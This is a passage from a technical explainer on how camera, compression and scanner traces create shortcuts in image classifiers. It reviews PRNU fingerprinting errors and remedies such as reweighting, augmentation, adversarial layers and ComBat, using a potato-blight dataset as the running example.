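| Galaxy S10, 12 megapixels | 18.1% |
| Huawei Mate 20 Pro, 20 megapixels | 27.4% |
| Huawei Mate 20 Pro, 40 megapixels | 0% |
| Fujifilm X-T30, 26 megapixels | 99.2% |

Serial numbers in the file headers confirmed that the Fujifilm pictures came from different cameras. Raising the threshold would not solve the problem, because false matches often scored well above the median true match. On the iPhone 11 Pro, most false matches were portrait-mode pictures, in which software blurs the background. For the other brands, Iuliani and colleagues found no single cause.

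Nisar Bhat and Bianchi (2022), in *Investigating Inconsistencies in PRNU-Based Camera Identification*, proposed a mechanism. They added a term to the usual model of a picture:

I = I₀ + I₀·K + θ + ε

K is still the pattern of the individual sensor and θ is other noise. The new term ε is a pattern that the phone's software adds on every phone of the same model. Forensic researchers call such patterns non-unique artefacts. ε is assumed to occur only in some pictures. Two pictures from different phones should then match if both contain ε, but not if only one does.

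Nisar Bhat and Bianchi tested this on 4,643 of the same Flickr pictures. For the Galaxy S10e, 99.8% of the comparisons between affected pictures from different phones exceeded the threshold, as the model predicts. For the Mate 20 Pro, only about 10% did, and they suggest this is because such phones add several different patterns. They also trained a classifier that recognised 98.8% of affected and 100% of unaffected test pictures. However, the test pictures apparently came from the same phones as the training pictures, and the classifier has to be trained on the exact phone model.

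An auditor may not be able to tell even from the model name whether a phone has the problem. Vázquez-Padín and colleagues found a repeating diagonal pattern in the international versions of the Galaxy S9, S9+, S10 and S10+, and PRNU could not tell these phones apart. The American versions have different chips and do not share this pattern. Iuliani and colleagues, who tested only American versions, found no false matches for the S9 and a rate of 0.6% for the S9+. The mid-range Galaxy A56, released in 2025, still adds a diagonal pattern. Most pictures from its series scored above 10,000 against fingerprints from the same model, whichever phone had taken them.

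Unprocessed raw files don't contain the diagonal pattern. A fingerprint that Vázquez-Padín and colleagues made from one S10's raw files gave no false matches and still matched 94% of that phone's ordinary pictures. This is little help when only JPEGs are available. Raw files also lose their advantage when they are developed in Adobe software, which adds another shared pattern. *The Adobe Hidden Feature and its Impact on Sensor Attribution* (2024) traces many false matches between digital SLR cameras to this Adobe pattern.

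Loison and colleagues instead correct the match score for one phone's fingerprint by subtracting the picture's average score for other phones of the same model and software version. If a picture scores 1,600 with phone A and 1,500 on average with the others, the shared pattern accounts for about 1,500, and only the remaining 100 is evidence for A. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the ordinary score detected 11% to 53% of true matches, depending on the model and software version, while the corrected score detected 44% to 94%. On iPhones running iOS 26.1, the correction raised the share from 11.2% to 93.8%, so the sensor's own pattern was evidently still present along with the shared one.

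These figures are preliminary. No group had more than six phones, and some had only 40 comparisons with the wrong phone, so a 5% rate in those groups means two false matches. The phone that took the picture was also always among the candidates. When the method tests a wrong phone, the true phone raises the average that the method subtracts, which makes the wrong phone easier to reject. The method loses this advantage when the picture comes from a phone outside the set.

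A false match of this kind is less serious in an audit than in a criminal case. The phone identified is wrong, but the two pictures did go through similar processing, which a network is more likely to learn than the sensor pattern. The auditor should treat such matches as evidence of a shared pipeline. If only some shooting modes add the pattern, the resulting groups may reflect modes instead of phones.

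### Subject matter in the fingerprint

Averaging noise residuals cancels the remains of the scene only if the scene changes from picture to picture. Söllinger, Debiasi and Uhl, in *Can you really trust the sensor's PRNU?*, studied eight collections of finger-vein scans, many of which show the device that positions the finger in the same place every time. If Ψ is what the denoiser leaves of this device, dividing the residual W by the image I gives

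W/I = (K + Ψ/I) + Ξ/I

where Ξ is the remaining noise. Averaging many scans reduces Ξ/I but not Ψ/I, so the positioning device becomes part of the estimated fingerprint. Suppose one of its edges leaves one grey level in the residual at a brightness of 100. This adds 0.01 to the estimate, twice the typical sensitivity difference in the worked example. Another scan can then match because it shows the same edge.

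Söllinger and colleagues check a PRNU fingerprint by denoising the scans and comparing them with it again. Denoising removes most of the PRNU, so the correlation should drop sharply. In several collections, it dropped much less for whole scans than for the finger region, so the fingerprint estimated from whole scans must have included image content from around the finger.

The institute would face the same problem if the valley farmer placed every leaf on the same ruled board. A camera fingerprint would correctly separate the two farms' photos, but the auditor might attribute the model's shortcut to the camera when it came from the board.

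Ordinary photographs also leave traces in a camera fingerprint estimated from them. In *On the Information Leakage Quantification of Camera Fingerprint Estimates*, Fernández-Menduiña and Pérez-González estimated a Nikon camera's fingerprint from 25 photographs and could make out details from four of them, including a car. They also calculated that a fingerprint made from 26 photographs contains at least 0.8 to 1.9 bits of information per pixel about those photographs, depending on which of ten cameras took them. Doubling the number of photographs lowers this minimum by at most half a bit in theory, and going from 26 to 50 usually lowered it by about 0.3 bits.

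They could also tell which photographs had gone into a fingerprint, and the same effect can mislead anyone who groups pictures by their residuals. Suppose a group of 50 pictures in the worked example contains one from another camera. That picture would correlate with the group's average at about 0.08, or some 20 standard deviations above chance, simply because it is part of that average. The auditor should leave each picture out of the average before testing whether it belongs.

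Networks trained to recognise cameras can instead learn what the pictures show. Hadwiger and Riess tested this on VISION, where each phone took its own pictures and many show similar scenes. When they split the pictures at random, a network identified the phone for 92.4% of the WhatsApp versions. When they kept pictures taken at about the same time together in either the training set or the test set, accuracy fell to 72.4%. For a network trained and tested only on original files, the same change lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 93.9%. Hadwiger and Riess attribute the loss to scene content, though software updates between earlier and later pictures could explain some of it. The drop may be larger on WhatsApp pictures because a network relies more on the subject when camera traces are weak.

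In an audit, a tool that learned to recognise camera A from photos of mostly diseased leaves might attribute any photo of a diseased leaf to camera A. Training the tool on photos of the same scenes from every camera, as in the Forchheim collection, removes this risk.

### Sources missing from the reference data

Many camera classifiers must choose from a fixed list, so they assign a picture from an unlisted phone to one of the listed ones. *An In-Depth Study on Open-Set Camera Model Identification* (Mendes Júnior, Bondi and colleagues, 2019) tested systems that can also label a picture "unknown". The systems were trained on 18 camera models and tested on pictures from those models and many others, including a Flickr collection with more than 250 models. The best system named the right model for 86% of pictures from known models and rejected 79% of pictures from unknown ones, but it wrongly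 assigned the other 21% to a known model. A stricter system, based on hand-designed measurements, rejected 99% of the unknown pictures but named the right model for only 17% of the known ones.

Suppose the institute has reference pictures only from cameras A and B, but a seasonal worker photographed 500 leaves with phone C. At the best system's rate, about 105 of these pictures would be wrongly attributed to A or B, and 395 would be marked "unknown". The auditor should test the unknown pictures for a link with the label, like any other group. If the worker photographed only blighted leaves, this group may be the clearest sign of a shortcut in the collection, even if the auditor doesn't know the phone's model.

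A phone in the reference data can also become an unknown source when its pictures go through processing that the reference pictures did not, as the Facebook pictures did.

### Fifty million comparisons

A collection of 10,000 pictures has 49,995,000 pairs. If the two pictures in nearly every pair come from different cameras, and one in 10,000 of those pairs is falsely matched, the auditor gets about 5,000 false links.

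False links are more misleading when there are fewer true ones. If 5,000 cameras took two pictures each, there would be only 5,000 true pairs, so half of the links would be false even if the method found every true one. If 100 cameras took 100 pictures each, there would be 495,000 true pairs, and a method that found only a tenth of them would still produce about ten true links for every false one.

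Even with that ratio, it isn't safe for an auditor to put every pair of linked pictures in the same group. With 100 cameras, each camera's pictures would have about 99 false links to pictures from other cameras, enough to join practically the whole collection into one group. Requiring several links, or comparing group averages, solves most of this problem if the false links are scattered at random. But non-unique artefacts produce false links concentrated between phones of the same model, where they reinforce each other.

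People can also remove or imitate traces deliberately, so an identification is less trustworthy if someone had a reason to disguise the picture's source.

### What a court needs and what a model needs

Iuliani and colleagues point out that investigators use PRNU matches as evidence in court. The court must decide whether a particular phone took a particular picture, and a mistake could convict an innocent person. Loison and colleagues therefore consider a false-positive rate of 5% too high for forensic work. A network can use much less certain traces, because a weak tendency across thousands of pictures can be enough to improve its predictions.

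Suppose a trace gives each picture a normally distributed score, and the average is half a standard deviation higher for source A than for source B. A forensic test that allows one false match in 100,000 would match only about one in 12,000 of A's pictures to A. But a classifier with its threshold halfway between the two averages would identify the source correctly 60% of the time. With 1,000 training pictures from each source, the difference between the averages is about 11 times its standard error, so a network has plenty of evidence to learn the trace from. By combining 16 independent traces of the same strength, it could be right 84% of the time.

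A failed forensic match therefore does not show that a dataset is free of source traces. The auditor can also take advantage of the number of images by comparing the average scores of blighted and healthy leaves, which may reveal a difference that is undetectable in any single picture. The difference could still come from the leaves themselves, so the auditor needs to measure it on comparable backgrounds.

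Matching a picture to the phone that took it does not prove that the trace harms the model, because the match doesn't show whether phone and disease are linked in the data or whether the trace survives in the small copies that reach the network. Retraining on data without that link, or swapping traces between pictures, tests for harm more directly. A grouping that assigns one picture in ten to the wrong phone can be good enough for these experiments, though that error rate is too high for evidence in court.

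## Removing the dependence once it is found

If tests show that the blight detector relies on the camera, the potato institute can collect new pictures, change how it uses the old ones, train the network differently, or correct the network after training. The earlier fixes are usually safer, because correcting a trained network requires separating the differences between pictures that come from the camera from those that come from the disease.

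### Photographing every class with every device

The surest remedy is to photograph blighted and healthy leaves in the same proportions with every camera, and to process all the files with the same software. Extra cameras do not help if each one photographs only one class, because each then gives the network another trace that predicts the class. In the bottle experiment, two phones that each photographed bottles from both manufacturers gave far better results than four phones that each photographed bottles from only one. Using a variety of cameras still matters, because a network trained on balanced photographs from two cameras may fail on a third that renders brown differently.

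If camera A took all the blighted pictures and camera B all the healthy ones, no later processing of the dataset alone can separate the effect of the disease from the effect of the camera. Suppose the blighted pictures have an average brightness of 120 and the healthy ones 100. The difference of 20 is the sum of a disease effect d and a camera effect c. The values d = 20 and c = 0 fit the data, but so do d = 0 and c = 20, or d = −10 and c = 30. Adding more pictures taken the same way would only make the estimate of the sum more precise. Resampling can't help either, because there are no pictures of healthy leaves from camera A to sample.

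Separating the two effects takes outside information. The institute could photograph some healthy leaves with both cameras, which would measure c directly, or a plant pathologist could say which differences blight can cause.

A dataset's records can tie an image's source to its label. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* points out that each source code in TCGA, a public archive of pathology slides, stands for one institution and one cancer type, so the code always identifies the type. An institution can have several codes, so it is better to group slides by institution when balancing the archive, because the link to cancer type may be incomplete at that level.

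### Resampling by provenance group

When the link is incomplete, the institute can weight its pictures so that camera and disease become unrelated. For a picture with label y from provenance group g, the weight is

w = P(y) · P(g) / P(y, g)

In the earlier example, source A supplied 800 blighted and 200 healthy leaves, and source B the reverse. To make all four combinations of source and leaf health count equally, each picture from the two common combinations gets a weight of 0.25/0.4, or 0.625, and each picture from the two rare ones gets 0.25/0.1, or 2.5. This weighting reduces precision to about that of 1,280 equally weighted pictures, instead of 2,000. Drawing the rare pictures more often has a similar effect, but the network may memorise them.

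Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, tested this kind of oversampling on chest X-rays. They selected training images so that the patient's sex predicted whether there was fluid around the lungs in 95% of cases. On test images with this link reversed, oversampling the rare combinations of sex and fluid raised the AUROC from 0.46 to 0.84.

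Errors in the provenance groups make balancing less effective. Suppose the forensic grouping assigns 10% of each source's pictures to the other source, and the institute balances the groups it measured. The measured correlation between group and disease falls to zero, but after weighting, about 64% of the blighted leaves still come from source A, compared with 36% of the healthy ones. The phi coefficient between true source and disease is therefore 0.28, almost half of the original 0.60.

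### Processing every picture alike

Resaving all pictures at one size and JPEG quality makes their headers identical and removes some differences in the pixels. Traces of earlier compression remain, because the gaps and peaks in the coefficient histograms also depend on each camera's original settings. Compression coarse enough to hide these traces would also damage the spots on the leaves.

Uniform processing also leaves differences in noise, colour and sharpening. It works best when both classes start from raw files or have matching processing histories, as with generated-image detectors trained on matched formats. The institute must process new pictures the same way when it uses the model.

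Compressing each training picture with a random JPEG setting teaches the network that the latest compression is unrelated to the label. The ImageNet network trained this way hardly encoded the JPEG setting. But any older traces that survive are still linked to the label.

### Blur, colour changes and greyscale

A developer can also randomly alter pictures during training, so that traces become unreliable cues. Stojnić and colleagues tested this on ordinary ImageNet, with no artificial link between traces and classes. They started from a ResNet50 trained with a standard set of random alterations, then removed some alterations or added others. Removing alterations often made the network more sensitive to traces.

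Adding Gaussian blur noticeably reduced sensitivity to processing traces and lowered accuracy only slightly, but it had little effect on sensitivity to camera traces. This is probably because compression, sharpening and resizing mainly affect fine detail, which blur removes, while cameras also differ in colour and contrast, which blur preserves. Combining blur with random colour changes and conversion to greyscale cut the distraction scores for JPEG, resizing and camera type by about half, and classification accuracy fell from 78.2% to 77.3%.

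The same combination raised accuracy from 26.4% to 30.0% on ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, and from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings and other renditions. Less reliance on traces may have contributed, but training on greyscale pictures should help with pencil drawings anyway, so these gains are weak evidence that it did.

The right alterations depend on the task. Colour changes do little harm when the network has to recognise a teapot, but they could hide a leaf's yellowing, which may be an early sign of disease. Colour changes may also not be enough alone, since some networks in the bottle experiment identified the phone almost perfectly despite them.

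### An adversarial layer after training

Retraining a large encoder is expensive, and a supplier's customer often can't do it. Stojnić and colleagues therefore left the encoder unchanged and added one linear layer, f, which transforms its representation x into a new one of the same length. They recompressed ImageNet pictures with known JPEG settings and trained the layer in two alternating steps:

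1. They froze f and trained a linear classifier, h, to identify the JPEG setting from f(x).
2. They froze h and trained f to make that classifier fail while preserving the rest of the representation.

In the second step, f minimises the sum of three terms:

- **Preservation:** −(α/N) Σ log σ(f(xᵢ)·xᵢ/τ). This term is small when each new representation points in a similar direction to the old one.
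- **Separation:** −(β/N²) Σ log[1 − σ(f(xᵢ)·f(xⱼ)/τ)], summed over pairs of different pictures with the same JPEG setting. It pushes these pictures apart, so that shared compression no longer makes them neighbours.
- **Confusion:** (γ/N) Σ KL(uniform ‖ h(f(xᵢ))). KL measures how far the classifier's predicted probabilities are from an equal probability for every setting.

Here N is the number of pictures, σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and τ controls how sharply the terms respond to similarity. The weights α, β and γ were 40, 20 and 1. The layer initially returned its input unchanged, and the researchers repeated the two steps ten times. The separation and confusion terms reduced sensitivity. The preservation term made little difference for a linear layer but became crucial when they replaced it with a more flexible network.

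The layer learned only from JPEG labels, but it also reduced sensitivity to other traces, including camera type. For the ResNet50, the results were:

| | Original | Random alterations | Linear layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy, JPEG | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
| Probe accuracy, manufacturer | 23.8% | 21.4% | 19.4% | 18.9% |
| Distraction, JPEG | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Distraction, resizing | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
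| Distraction, camera type | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Classification accuracy | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

Even with both remedies, a probe identified the JPEG setting 24.7% of the time, compared with 16.7% by random guessing. If the layer is invertible, a new linear probe can in principle undo it exactly, so the lower distraction scores are more informative than the lower probe scores.

The layer also helped many released encoders on unusual test sets such as drawings and corrupted photographs. The most sensitive encoders, the vision-language models and supervised ConvNeXts, gained the most. The layer sometimes harmed encoders that were fairly insensitive, such as DINOv2. These encoders have little trace information to lose, so the layer may mainly disturb useful features. The institute should measure an encoder's sensitivity before adding such a layer.

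### Adjusting measurements from each hospital

Researchers who pool brain scans often correct measurements taken from the images, such as the thickness of the cortex. The standard method, ComBat, came from genetics. Jodoin, Edde and colleagues (2025), in *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI*, explain its model, which describes a measurement y as

y = α + x·β + γ + δ·ε

where α is the overall average, x holds the person's age and sex, β their effects, and ε the remaining variation. The site adds a shift γ (location) and multiplies the remaining variation by δ (scale). ComBat estimates both for every site and computes the corrected value

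y′ = α + x·β + (y − α − x·β − γ)/δ

Suppose people of a certain age and sex have an average cortical thickness of 2.5 mm with a standard deviation of 0.10 mm, but one site's scanner gives an average of 2.7 mm and a standard deviation of 0.15 mm. Then γ is 0.2 and δ is 1.5. A reading of 2.4 mm is 0.3 mm below that site's average, so ComBat corrects it to 2.5 − 0.3/1.5, or 2.3 mm. For small sites, ComBat also pulls the estimates of γ and δ towards their typical values across all the site's measurements, because estimates based on only a few people are unreliable.

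Estimating the correction from patients as well as healthy people can hide disease. Suppose half the people at this site are patients whose readings average 2.3 mm. The site's overall average is now 2.5 mm and its standard deviation 0.25 mm, so ComBat estimates no shift and a scale of 2.5. It corrects the average patient to 2.42 mm, only 0.08 mm below normal. Estimating the correction from healthy people alone would have given 2.23 mm. Jodoin and colleagues found this effect in real scans: when they included people with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment in the estimate, ComBat moved them into the normal range. They recommend using only healthy people. *Robust-ComBat* (2026) addresses this problem using simulated sites where 3% to 80% of people are ill.

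ComBat also assumes that age and sex have the same effect at every site. In Jodoin and colleagues' tests, 16 to 32 people per site gave reasonable results, and an age range of more than 40 years worked best. Errors were much larger when one site had only men and the other only women, even when the formula included sex, because site and sex always occurred together. *Detect and Correct Bias in Multi-Site Neuroimaging Datasets* (2020) extends ComBat to distinguish variables to keep, such as age, from variables to remove, such as the scanner's manufacturer, but the extension can't separate variables that always occur together.

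In the brain-scan encoder that Rahbar studied, ComBat lowered the site score from 0.94 to 0. Balanced accuracy for predicting sex at new sites rose from 58.0% to 61.6%, but the gain was not significant. For autism diagnosis, ComBat did better than deleting the site directions because it was set to preserve the diagnosis. But this setting requires each person's diagnosis as an input, which a hospital does not have for a new patient.

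### Teaching pathology encoders to ignore the scanner

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* introduces SPECTRA, a method that trains small additions to an encoder using images of the same tissue with different stains and scanners. Its training data come from slides of 46 tissue types, prepared with 13 staining protocols and scanned on seven scanners. At each step, the encoder receives image patches from 900 locations under two combinations of stain and scanner. Given a patch from one combination, it must find the patch from the same location among the 900 from the other. All the candidates have the same stain and scanner, so recognising the stain or scanner does not help.

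SPECTRA raised the PathoROB robustness score of all seven encoders tested, for example from 0.470 to 0.836 for Phikon-v2. SPECTRA also used this score to decide when to stop training, so these gains overstate the benefit. Better evidence comes from 38 classification tasks that were not used in that decision, where the average AUROC rose by between 0.009 and 0.038.

*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, from the company Waiv, reports a similar average improvement for ten encoders, from 0.72 to 0.87. Before fine-tuning, automatic clusters of Phikon-v2's representations of lymph-node tissue partly matched the medical centres but not the presence of cancer. Afterwards, they matched the presence of cancer but not the centres, even though the fine-tuning had not used data from those centres. The paper does not disclose the fine-tuning method, so other groups can't reproduce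 it.

### Splitting the representation in two

Müller and Berens compared methods that separate disease information from an unwanted attribute within the network. Most split the representation into one part that predicts the disease and another that predicts the attribute, and penalise statistical dependence between the two. The adversarial method instead trains a single representation to make the attribute harder for a classifier to predict.

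The researchers tested the methods on the X-rays described above and on retinal scans, where a filter that removed a narrow band of detail was correlated with the disease in the training data. The table gives the AUROC for the disease when the link was reversed. It also shows how accurately a simple classifier recovered sex from the part of the representation used for the disease, where guessing would give 50%.

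| Method | AUROC, X-rays | AUROC, retina | Sex recovered, X-rays | Training time, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% | 6 min |
| Oversampling | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% | 2 min |
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% | 19 min |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% | 14 min |
| Distance correlation and oversampling | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% | 3 min |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% | 52 min |
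| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% | 5 min |

Oversampling did nearly as well as the best methods on the X-rays, though it left more information about sex in the representation. It is the simplest option, so it makes sense to try first. Adding a penalty on distance correlation, a measure that is zero only when two variables are independent, helped more on the retinal scans.

The paper's formula for maximum mean discrepancy measures whether the two parts of the representation have the same distribution, not whether they are independent, which is probably why the method did poorly. Two identical copies would pass this test despite being completely dependent on each other.

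None of the unwanted attributes came from a real difference between scanners. The benefits were generally small when the link in training was moderate.

### What a remedy can take away

Removing a trace can also remove evidence of disease that overlaps with it. When Rahbar deleted the site directions at every stage of the brain-scan network, the Dice score fell from 0.89 to 0.79 for the cerebral white matter, but from 0.88 to 0.04 for the thalamus. An average over the whole brain would hide how unevenly the removal affects a diagnosis.

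A drop in accuracy can also mean that the remedy worked. After SPECTRA was applied, accuracy on one set of TCGA classification tasks fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of five percentage points in those 20. If institution and cancer type are linked in both the training and test slides, an encoder that ignores the institution loses a cue that helped on this test. It may just as easily have lost real information about the tissue, and the results don't show which happened. Testing on slides from institutions that each supplied several cancer types would help distinguish the two.

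Low-level traces can themselves be evidence that an image was generated. In Stojnić and colleagues' test, networks that were more sensitive to compression detected generated images somewhat better, although file formats may have contributed to this result. A developer can keep the original encoder for detecting generated images and use the adversarial layer only for recognising subjects.

### Measuring again

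After any remedy, the institute should repeat the tests on pictures that it did not use to choose or tune that remedy:

- **Accuracy for each combination of camera and class.** An average can improve while blighted leaves from one camera get worse. The test should also include the reversed link.
- **The effect of exchanging the trace.** A newly trained probe can also show what information remains, but the classifier used during adversarial training can't, because the layer learned to defeat that particular classifier.
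- **Other traces and visible cues.** A network that loses one shortcut may adopt another. Müller and Berens warn of this, even though the adversarial layer reduced sensitivity to several traces at once.
- **Performance on the real task.** The institute should check early and mild blight separately, where the useful signal is weakest. It should also check whether leaves given a 70% chance of blight have it about 70% of the time, because resampling changes the disease rate the network learns from. SPECTRA made predicted probabilities less accurate for four of its seven encoders, even though classification mostly improved.
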